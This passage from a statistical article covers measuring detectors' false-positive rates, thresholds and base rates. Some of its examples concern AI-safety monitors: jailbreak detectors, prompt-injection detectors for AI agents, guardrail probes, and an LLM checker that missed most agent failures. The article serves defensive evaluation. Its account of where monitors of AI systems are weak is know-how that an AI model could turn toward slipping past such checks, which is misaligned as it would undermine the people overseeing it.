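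Abbasi and colleagues traced a shift of this kind in the detector that counts tool calls. They trained it on four of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking and email, and tested it on the fifth, where every tool was new, so all its tool counts were zero. Because the detector compares each count with its average in training, these zeros added between 1.65 and 1.90 to every session's total. The FPR in these domains rose from between 12% and 32%, when their tools were familiar, to between 50% and 72%.

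A detector can also fail in a new domain because its threshold no longer fits, even when it can process the new inputs. The detector that uses numerical summaries of text handles a new tool's name like any other text, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every new domain. But in three domains its totals for benign sessions were 5 to 7 higher than in training, and its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In the other two, the threshold was too high, and the detector caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of attacks.

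Setting thresholds on tidy data also makes detectors look better than they are in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that examine a language model's internal computation. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the benign prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target.

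The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could have produced an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs, so the high FPRs were due mainly to the kind of prompt. Thresholds also transferred better between the two sets of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

Setting a new threshold on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but detection fell because much of it had depended on accepting the extra false alarms. For MTK on Llama-2, the average share of attacks caught across 12 types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On one type, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it caught them all, because most of the attacks' scores lay in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold.

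Leave-one-dataset-out testing can measure this problem if the researcher fixes the threshold before looking at the held-out dataset. *Confidently Wrong* describes an evaluation called Gate AI that does this at a low false positive rate. Choosing the best threshold for each held-out dataset would hide the problem. In Fomin's experiment, those best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and finding the right one required labels from the new source.

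A deployer can adjust a threshold without labels by choosing one that raises a desired number of alarms on local data. This can limit the workload, but it doesn't make the detector better at ranking attacks above benign sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this method with 200 unlabeled sessions from each new domain, and it reduced the tool-counting detector's average FPR to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector that reads the order of tool calls caught only 12% to 27% of them.

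### Is leaving out a whole source too pessimistic?

Many deployers can collect training data from the place where they will use a detector, such as a company's own network. For them, a test on an entirely unfamiliar source doesn't measure the performance they should expect. Leaving out a source also removes training data that the final model will have. With only two or three sources, that could be a large part of the variety in the data.

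Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured this bias directly. They had 103,438 recordings of heart activity from five sources, including hospitals in China and the United States. They set one source aside to stand in for a new one and used the other four to estimate performance, once with random folds and once by leaving out each of the four in turn. Then they trained a model on all four, tested it on the source they had set aside and compared the result with both estimates. They repeated this for each of the five sources.

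| Model | Average error of random folds | Average error of leaving out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer neural network | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 |

The errors are in AUROC, averaged across diagnoses, and positive numbers mean the estimate was too high. Random folds gave estimates that were too high for every model. Leaving out sources gave estimates that were slightly too low for the two neural networks and almost exactly right on average for the others. Individual estimates could still be far off, with a standard deviation of 0.137 for the residual network. Five targets are also too few to measure a small bias precisely, and heart recordings don't involve attackers. But the design tests the objection more directly than the security studies do, and leaving out sources gave estimates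 that were at most slightly too low on average, even with only four sources for training.

Even leaving out one dataset can be too lenient a test. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, both contain direct requests for harmful content. When he left out one at a time, the classifier recognised 71.1% of their prompts. When he left out both, it recognised 44.6%. With only one left out, the classifier still trained on similar prompts from the other, which would not happen with a new kind of attack.

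However, a stricter split doesn't always lower the score. Each session in AgentDrift has an invented setting, with a user, a company, contacts and a date, and 99.3% of the test sessions share their setting with a training session. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the settings separate, none of 25 comparisons showed a statistically clear fall in AUROC, even though the overlap looks like serious leakage. Leaving out whole tasks made no clear difference either. AUROC rose by 0.023 for the tool-counting detector and fell by 0.020 for the detector using the order of calls, and both changes could be due to chance.

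By contrast, MCPShield, another study of agent detectors, found that random splits inflated the AUROC by up to 25.8 points compared with splits that kept tasks separate. The results probably differ because MCPShield's detectors could recognise a task from features such as its tool names, whereas all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same tools. Leaving out tasks in AgentDrift therefore removes little information that a detector relies on.

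Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools in the AgentDrift test set. Removing these familiar names had a clear effect.

| Share of tool calls with a familiar tool | General behaviour | Behaviour and tool counts | Behaviour and order of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely, and the tool-counting detector lost its lead over the simplest one when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. Someone who chose a detector using a random split would have picked the worst one for an organisation with new tools. Hiding a random 20% of tool names during training prevented part of the drop in performance. With this change, the detector that uses the order of calls scored 0.794 with no familiar tools and did no worse on the original test.

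Cross-validation should therefore leave out whatever will be new when the detector is in use. A company whose agents will use the same tools for new tasks should leave out tasks, while a supplier selling to many companies should leave out companies, because its next customer won't be in the training data. Leinonen and colleagues make the same distinction for hospitals and consider random folds suitable when several hospitals build a model for their own use.

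Local data can also create a new shortcut. Most organisations have plenty of ordinary traffic and few confirmed attacks, so an obvious way to adapt a detector is to combine their own benign records with attacks from a public dataset. Every local record would then be benign and every outside record malicious, just as in the Android dataset with Chinese malware. The detector could score perfectly in cross-validation by recognising the organisation's own network, then classify any attack on that network as benign. To prevent this, each source has to supply both classes, for instance by adding benign records from the public dataset and staging some attacks on the local network. The test should also include local attacks, to reveal whether the detector has learned only to recognise the network.

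## How many benign examples does it take to prove a very low false-positive rate?

Even a test on the right kind of traffic can be too small. A detector that wrongly flags one benign item in 1,000 has a 37% chance of flagging none in a test of 1,000 benign items. A test with no false positives can therefore put an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

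If the FPR is p and the items are independent, the detector makes no mistake on n benign items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a serious complication can rule out only complication rates above 1%.

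The table applies the limit to a detector that catches 90% of attacks on the example network, which has 999,000 benign events and 1,000 attacks a day.

| Benign items tested, none flagged | Upper limit on FPR | False alarms a day at the limit | Precision at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | 97% |
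| 299,572 | 0.0010% | 10 | 99% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the figure in the last row for tests of whether language models produce harmful output, which use the same arithmetic.

A detector's true FPR must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true FPR is exactly at the limit of one in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of flagging none of 299,572 benign items. For an 80% chance, it needs a true FPR of about one in 1.3 million.

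Some researchers replace a measured FPR of zero with 1/n, where n is the number of benign examples. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this to compare a detector's FPR before and after a change to the language model it guards, because the ratio of the two rates is useless if either is zero. The substitution makes the ratio usable, but 1/n is not an upper limit on the true FPR. With 1,000 examples, 1/n is 0.1%, and a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would produce no false positives in 37% of such tests.

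### What if the detector makes a few mistakes?

The same reasoning works for any number of false positives. The upper limit is the FPR at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%.

| False positives found | Upper limit on FPR | Benign items needed to show an FPR below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1.05 million |
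| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1.70 million |

An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, has a lower limit as well and usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For the example detector's ten false positives in 1,000 items, the interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The measured rate gives a precision of 8.3% on the example network, but the true precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

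The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs no special software. If f is the measured rate and z is 1.96, its limits are:

(f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the example detector, this gives 0.54% to 1.83%. The more familiar formula, f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n), fails when there are no false positives, because it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

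*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports its result well. Its scanner for malicious add-ons to AI agents flagged none of 270 benign ones, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 1.4% for the false-positive rate (the one-sided limit would be 1.1%). The paper also warns that its benign add-ons were artificial, and that real ones, which often run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test, a difference the interval does not account for.

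It takes more data to measure an FPR than to show that it is below some limit. The measurement's accuracy depends mainly on the number of false positives. About 15 are enough to get within 50% of the true rate most of the time, and about 100 to get within 20%. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) use the 50% standard and conclude that testers need about a million benign files to measure FPRs between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. They also show that a small test is more likely to understate a low FPR than to overstate it.

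*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) calls for a test large enough to expect 100 false positives at the target rate. For a target of one in 100,000, that means ten million benign files. The paper's largest test had 2,834,441. A group of neural networks set for that target flagged 12 of them and caught 80% of the malware. Twelve false positives are too few to measure the rate closely, so the exact confidence interval is wide, from about two to seven in a million. But the whole interval is below the target of ten in a million, so the detector met the target on files of that kind.

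### Whisper Leak's projection of 100% precision

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to tell from encrypted traffic whether a conversation with a language model was about a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 language models, using up to 11,716 unrelated Quora questions as negatives for each. They projected precision for an eavesdropper who sees 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 of the models, projected precision was 100% at 5% to 20% recall. Microsoft's blog post about the study, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes this as "no false alarms" but adds that the volume and diversity of the test data limit the projections.

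At this ratio, the precision formula becomes:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × FPR)

If the test produced no false positives at a given recall, the calculated precision is 100%, even assuming ten million other conversations per target.

A test with no false positives is stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate when it includes more negatives, but the paper doesn't state how many each test had. It describes holding out a fifth of the target questions for testing but assigns all the negatives to training and validation. For four models, projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which corresponds to one false positive in about 2,350 negatives, and no model has a value between 10.5% and 100%. Most likely, each test had about 2,343 negatives, a fifth of 11,716, and a single false positive lowered projected precision from 100% to 10.5%.

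The table shows the lowest precision compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that produced no false positives. It gives this figure for that number of negatives and for all 11,716, which is the most generous assumption about how many the tests covered.

| | 2,343 negatives | 11,716 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on FPR | 0.128% | 0.026% |
| False alarms per target conversation at the limit | 12.8 | 2.6 |
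| Lowest precision at 5% recall | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Lowest precision at 20% recall | 1.5% | 7% |

The result is compatible with high precision but doesn't establish it. If the true FPR were one in a million, precision at 20% recall would be 95%, and a test of this size would almost certainly produce no false positives. To show that precision is at least 50% at that recall, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 benign examples without a false positive, and to show that it is at least 90%, about 1.35 million.

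McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively but argue that their consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. Seventeen clean tests are less likely to be luck than one. Pooling them into one test of 39,831 negatives would raise the lowest precision at 20% recall to about 21%, but this would be too generous because the 17 models are selected for their clean results and all the tests drew on the same Quora questions. McDonald and Bar Or also collected a larger dataset for one model, with roughly 109,000 negatives, but they report only its AUPRC, which isn't enough to calculate the FPR at a particular threshold.

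### Why do correlated items count for less?

All these limits assume independent items. Benign items from one computer, user or template tend to set off a detector together or not at all, so a thousand of them may contain little more information than one.

A common correction divides the number of items by a factor that depends on the average group size m and the correlation ρ between errors in the same group:

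effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 300,000 benign records come from 50 computers, 6,000 from each. If the correlation between records from the same computer is 0.01, the effective sample size is about 4,900. The upper limit on the false-positive rate after a test with no false positives then rises from 0.001% to about 0.06%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and advises against using the effective size to calculate the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. It is better to report the exact interval for the actual counts, together with one from a model that lets the error rate vary between groups.

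The effect can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions, divided into 588 groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups tripled the margin of error, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. Miller's correction estimates the correlation within groups from the scores, so it can't reveal whether false positives would come in clusters if the test produced none.

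A cautious tester can count groups instead of items. If the detector flags nothing on any of the 50 computers, the rule for zero errors shows only that it would raise false alarms on fewer than 5.8% of similar computers over a similar period. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, also counts groups. It reports no false results among 20 components, or among 54 combinations of component and operating regime. It bases its safety claim on the 20 components, which give an upper limit of 13.9%, although the 54 combinations would have given 5.4%.

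False positives can be just as concentrated when there are many of them. *SweepSketch* (2026) tested a detector on 11.6 million benign packets from 5,712 blocks of network addresses. The detector looks for attacks that flood many addresses at once, and all 1,164 of its initial alarms came from one block. An interval that treated these as 1,164 independent errors would look very precise, but the number of alarms on another network would depend on whether it had a block like that one.

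Samples recorded close together in time can also form groups. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports an FPR of 2.92% for a system that automatically disconnects suspicious devices. This rate represents four false positives in 137 benign windows of about a minute each. The exact interval would be 0.8% to 7.3% if the windows were independent, but they all come from one continuous session, so the real uncertainty is greater.

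### Choosing the threshold on the same items

The limits also assume that the developer didn't choose the threshold on the same benign items. Reusing them makes the measured FPR too low on average. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of them. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation was no better.

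Their remedy is to leave a margin by setting aside benign items not used in training and allowing only as many false positives as keep the upper limit on the false-positive rate within the target. With 10,000 items and a target of 0.1%, their threshold allows four false positives, rather than the ten that would make up 0.1% of the items. The minimum number of items is the same as for a test with no false positives, which is 299,572 for a target of one in 100,000. The guarantee assumes that the items are independent, and it fails if the developer tries several detectors on the same items and keeps the best. McDonald and Bar Or's projections use the best-performing type of classifier for each language model, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

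Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had either chosen thresholds on the test set or not explained how they chose them. Choosing thresholds on separate validation files changed the TPR at a given FPR by more than 30% in some cases. Even then, a detector can exceed its target FPR. One detector's threshold was set for an FPR of 0.1%, using about 2.5 million validation files and a 10% safety margin, but its FPR on the test files was 0.149%. With so many files, chance can't explain the gap, so the validation and test files probably differed.

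### Using unlabelled traffic

When attacks are rare, almost every unflagged item is benign, so reviewers need to check only the flagged ones. This matters because few organisations could label 300,000 items by hand.

1. Fix the detector and its threshold.
2. Run it on a large amount of live traffic without letting it block anything. Engineers call this a shadow run.
3. Review the flagged items, or a random sample if there are too many.
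4. Divide the number of false positives by the number of items that aren't confirmed attacks.

On the example network, a day's shadow run would flag 10,890 of 1,000,000 events. The 100 undetected attacks would be counted as benign, but this would change the calculated FPR only from 1% to 0.9999%. Reviewing a random 500 of the flagged events would give the precision, 8.3%, to within about 2.4 percentage points, without needing the base rate. The run can't measure the TPR, because reviewers never see the attacks that the detector misses.

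The review is essential because when the new detector flags something the old one let through, either could be wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for screening what AI agents do, notes that disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one are not estimates of either error rate.

Live traffic also contains hard-to-classify benign files that collected datasets may lack. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 benign files found when a company first deployed a detector of malicious macros, the small programs inside office documents. Successive versions of the detector flagged these files because their large, complex macros behaved much like malware. If many employees open such a file every day, it can keep causing false alarms.

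### Attacks hidden in the benign pool

A pool of supposedly benign items may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If a share c of the pool is malicious, the apparent FPR is:

apparent FPR = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

Suppose a detector has an FPR of one in 100,000 and a TPR of 90%. In a day's traffic from the example network, it flags ten benign events and 900 attacks. If its developers assume all the traffic is benign, they will calculate an FPR of 0.091%, 91 times the true rate. By the same calculation, a detector that missed every attack would appear to have a much lower FPR. Reviewing the flagged items corrects the estimate, provided the reviewers can recognise the attacks.

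Cleaning the pool automatically can cause the opposite error, a measured FPR that is too low. If a tester removes everything that existing tools flag, some of the benign items that look most like attacks will go too. Labels based on a vote among antivirus programs can also make the FPR too low, because when most of the programs wrongly flag the same harmless file, the vote counts their mistakes as correct detections. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) found that majority voting could substantially understate the false-positive rates of Kaspersky and McAfee.

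Waiting makes labels more reliable, because antivirus companies may at first misclassify new files. Berlin and Saxe propose withholding updates from the detector for several months, such as 100 days, and then testing it on files that appeared during that time. A team that reviews flagged traffic could likewise recheck its doubtful cases after a few months.

### Reporting a lower limit on precision

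A supplier can put the upper limit on the FPR into the precision formula and report the resulting lower limit on precision at a stated base rate. That limit is more informative than "100% precision", but it is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using a cautious 95% limit in further calculations can backfire, and recommends using everything known about the rate and the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic still, as would happen if the supplier also used a lower limit for the TPR.

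The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test. After a test with no false positives, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. For Whisper Leak at 20% recall, with 2,343 negatives, a prior that treats all FPRs as equally likely gives a median precision of about 6%, while another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 17%. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, so the difference shows that the test alone leaves precision very uncertain.

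Whatever method a supplier uses, readers can check the result only if they know the number of benign items, the number of false positives, how the items were grouped and how the developer chose the threshold. These details are often missing. Kaur looked for similar details in nine public documents about the safety of leading AI models. Only one result included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials, and none included information about how the trials were related.

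## How can a laboratory result be converted into a forecast for one deployment?

Someone who knows a detector's error rates can forecast how it will perform on a particular network. There are four steps.

1. Fix the threshold using training or validation data, before looking at the test set.
2. Measure the TPR and FPR at that threshold on items like those the detector will meet in use, counted in the same unit and with a similar share of hard negatives.
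3. Estimate the base rate, or at least a plausible range for it.
4. Calculate precision and the number of alarms per day across that range.

Suppose the owner of the example network knows only that somewhere between 0.001% and 1% of its million daily events are malicious.

| Base rate | Attacks caught a day | False alarms a day | Total alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% |
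| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |

At base rates up to about 0.1%, nearly all the alarms are false and the total number of alarms hardly changes, so the owner can plan staffing without knowing exactly how common attacks are. But precision rises almost in proportion to the base rate. Uncertainty about the FPR affects both the number of alarms and the precision. The results of the test on 1,000 benign items are consistent with an FPR anywhere from 0.48% to 1.83%, which at a base rate of 0.1% means between 5,700 and 19,200 alarms a day.

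*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares this kind of calculation with carrying a precision figure over from one dataset to another. One detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of items were positive. On a third, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 0.183, and the precision formula gave 0.177. This is a fair test of the arithmetic, but the calculation used the third dataset's true base rate and TPR, which a forecaster would have to estimate.

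Forecasting the number of alarms makes detectors easy to compare. Abbasi and colleagues calculated alarms per 1,000 agent sessions, assuming that 2% of sessions, or 20, are attacks. The detector that counts tool calls would raise 203 alarms and catch about 15 of the attacks. The detector that reads the order of tool calls would raise only 58 alarms and catch about 14, as long as the tools are familiar. This second detector's threshold was supposed to catch 80% of attacks but caught only 68% in the test, so a forecast should use the measured TPR, not the intended one.

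### Estimating the base rate from the alarm rate

The base rate is usually the hardest input to obtain. Alarms from a running detector provide some information about it, because more attacks produce more alarms, but the share of items flagged is a poor estimate of the share that are positive. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) makes this point for medical screening. On the example network, the detector flags 1.089% of events, almost 11 times the share that are malicious.

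The alarm rate is a mixture of true and false alarms:

alarm rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example network, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the correct answer. Machine-learning researchers also call the formula "adjusted count". *AuAu* (2026) uses it under that name to measure authoritarian leanings in language models' answers.

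The formula works well when positives are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-ons for AI agents and flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. With a TPR of 82.5% and an FPR of 5.8%, the corrected share is 26.5%. If the FPR were one percentage point higher, the corrected share would be only slightly lower, at 25.5%.

On the example network, an error in the FPR one-twentieth of that size changes the estimate by more than half.

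| FPR on the network | Base rate implied by an alarm rate of 1.089% |
|---|---|
| 0.95% | 0.156% |
| 1.00% | 0.100% |
| 1.05% | 0.044% |
| 1.10% | −0.012% |

The formula subtracts the FPR from the alarm rate. When attacks are rare, these two numbers are almost equal, so a small error in either is large compared with their difference. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed alarm rate at any base rate. Software that silently replaces a negative result with zero hides this useful warning from its users.

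Their review also gives the variance of the estimate. If A is the alarm rate among n monitored items, and the error rates come from m malicious and r benign test items, then:

variance = [A(1 − A)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/r] / (TPR − FPR)²

When π is small, the term for the TPR is close to zero, which leaves the term for the FPR. The example detector was tested on 1,000 benign items, which gives a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, three and a half times the base rate. Monitoring the network for longer would barely reduce this error. To estimate a base rate of 0.1% to within half its value, the owner would need to measure the FPR on about 190,000 labeled benign items.

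Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a study of 225 pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The formula lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the FPR, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

Even a large test can't correct for an FPR that differs between the laboratory and the field. A 2020 study tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for signs of past coronavirus infection, and 1.5% were positive. An FPR of 1.5% would produce that many positives even if nobody were infected. The study's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020)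 develop this approach in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. A security team could do the same by treating the FPR as varying from network to network.

There is a better way if analysts review alarms anyway. Precision times the alarm rate is the share of all events that are correctly flagged attacks, so:

π = precision × alarm rate / TPR

The estimate no longer depends on the FPR. On the example network, reviewing 500 randomly chosen alarms would place the base rate between about 0.07% and 0.13%. This is far less work than labeling 190,000 benign items, and it uses alarms from the network itself.

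The estimate still depends on the TPR. If the detector catches half as many attacks as its developers believe, the true base rate is twice the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme example, a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one case it flagged nothing. The paper argues that a reported failure rate of zero from such a checker puts no limit on the true rate unless people label some of the items independently. It also warns against applying a recall measured per kind of failure to an alarm rate counted per turn of conversation.

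### Correcting a detector's probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability that an item is malicious. Such a probability is right only for the base rate of the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for a new base rate, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

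Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives an event a 0.9 probability of being malicious, or odds of 9. On the example network, the corrected odds are 9 / 999, a probability of only 0.9%. The corrected probability reaches 50% only when the model outputs 0.999. The correction doesn't change how events are ranked, so the ROC curve and AUROC stay the same.

If the new base rate is unknown, the same formula can help estimate it. Saerens and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for data with hidden labels.

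1. Start with the base rate of the training data as a guess.
2. Correct every new item's probability for the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The example detector can be treated as reporting only two probabilities, both correct for balanced data: 98.9% for events it flags and 9.2% for the rest. On the network, the estimated share of attacks falls from 50% to 10.2%, then 2.1%, then 0.93%. It approaches 0.1% more and more slowly, and is still 0.44% after five rounds, 0.21% after ten and 0.13% after twenty. Saerens and colleagues found five rounds sufficient in a simulation, but the rarer class there always made up at least 10% of the items. Stopping after five rounds on the example network would overestimate the number of attacks more than fourfold.

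They compared EM with an older method based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier assigns items of each true class to each predicted class. The task was to use a neural network trained on balanced data to estimate the share of one class in new data.

| Data | True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
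| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

Rough estimates were good enough to improve decisions. On the diabetes data, correcting the probabilities with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, and knowing the true share would have raised it to 78.3%. But the EM estimates of that share were off by two to five percentage points, which is 20 to 50 times the base rate on the example network.

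The confusion-matrix method probably did worse partly because the researchers filled in the matrix from the training data, where a model makes unusually few mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) avoid this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The calculation below applies their version to the example detector's error rates.

1. Split the labeled data in half and train a model on one half.
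2. Run it on the other half and record the share of items in each cell of the matrix. On balanced data, 45% are malicious and flagged, 5% malicious and missed, 0.5% benign and flagged, and 49.5% benign and passed.
3. Run it on unlabeled events from the network and record the share it flags (1.089%) and the share it passes (98.911%).
4. Find the weights for malicious items (w_m) and benign items (w_b) that make the laboratory shares add up to the network's:

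0.45 × w_m + 0.005 × w_b = 0.01089

0.05 × w_m + 0.495 × w_b = 0.98911

5. Multiply each weight by its class's share of the labeled data.

The solution is w_m = 0.002 and w_b = 1.998, so the base rate is 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.1%. With two classes, this method is equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The matrix becomes useful when there are more classes, such as malware families. Unlike EM, the method doesn't need accurate probabilities, only predictions that differ enough between the classes.

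Lipton and colleagues then train a new model in which each item counts according to its class's weight. The estimated weight for a rare class can be negative, in which case they set it to zero. In a two-class detector, a zero weight for attacks would mean training on no attacks, so a team that gets a negative weight should keep its old model.

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), these two approaches still dominate. The paper's method beat EM on two standard image datasets, but those results are little evidence of how it would perform on a class that makes up one item in a thousand.

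### What if more than the base rate has changed?

All these methods assume a pure prior shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested methods for estimating class shares under several other kinds of shift. Many that worked well under prior shift did badly under the others, and none worked well under all of them.

On the example network, the base-rate estimate becomes wrong if the detector's FPR or TPR changes. If a new backup program raises the FPR from 1% to 1.1%, the alarm rate rises and the formula gives a base rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If attackers learn to evade the detector and the TPR drops from 90% to 45%, the formula gives 0.05%, about half the true rate. The second error is more dangerous because the owner may relax just as the detector is failing.

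*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has the same ambiguity in its estimates of how much of the web is machine-written. Its detectors may have become better or worse at recognising such text since they were calibrated, and the paper acknowledges that only a prior assumption can separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of machine-written text.

A correction based on the wrong error rates can be worse than none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for a language model that grades the answers of two others. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates introduces a bias that grows as the grader's TPR − FPR shrinks. In one simulation, once the grader's TPR − FPR differed by 0.3 between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw grades. With real biology questions, one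 corrected comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

As a check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the labeled items to match the estimated base rate, then comparing their features with those of the unlabeled items. A large mismatch means that something besides the base rate has changed. But on a network with 999 benign events for every attack, the comparison is almost entirely between benign events, so it could reveal the new backup program but would probably miss the attackers' new methods.

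### Choosing a threshold from costs

Once the probabilities are right for the network, Ulvila and Gaffney's cost rule gives a threshold for single items. If an item has probability p of being malicious and a miss costs as much as C false alarms, ignoring the item has an expected cost of p × C and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so flagging is cheaper when:

p > 1 / (C + 1)

The last column of the table gives the threshold for the example network, converted back to the scale of a model trained on balanced data.

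| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if the corrected probability exceeds | Same threshold on the uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.990 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.909 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.666 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.500 |

A developer who applied the 0.2% threshold to uncorrected scores would flag every event scoring above 0.002. Singh and colleagues therefore advise users to derive thresholds from their own base rate. An error in that rate matters less for the threshold than for precision. If the base rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the threshold for C = 500 would rise from 0.666 to 0.952.

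A team that can investigate only 100 events a day should instead investigate the 100 with the highest scores, and does not need to know the base rate to choose them.

### What resampling in training does to probabilities and thresholds

A model trained on data rebalanced by copying items, discarding items or weighting classes learns probabilities that apply to the rebalanced data. If one training item in 1,000 is malicious and the developer rebalances the classes to 50:50, an event with a true 1% chance of being malicious gets a score of about 0.91.

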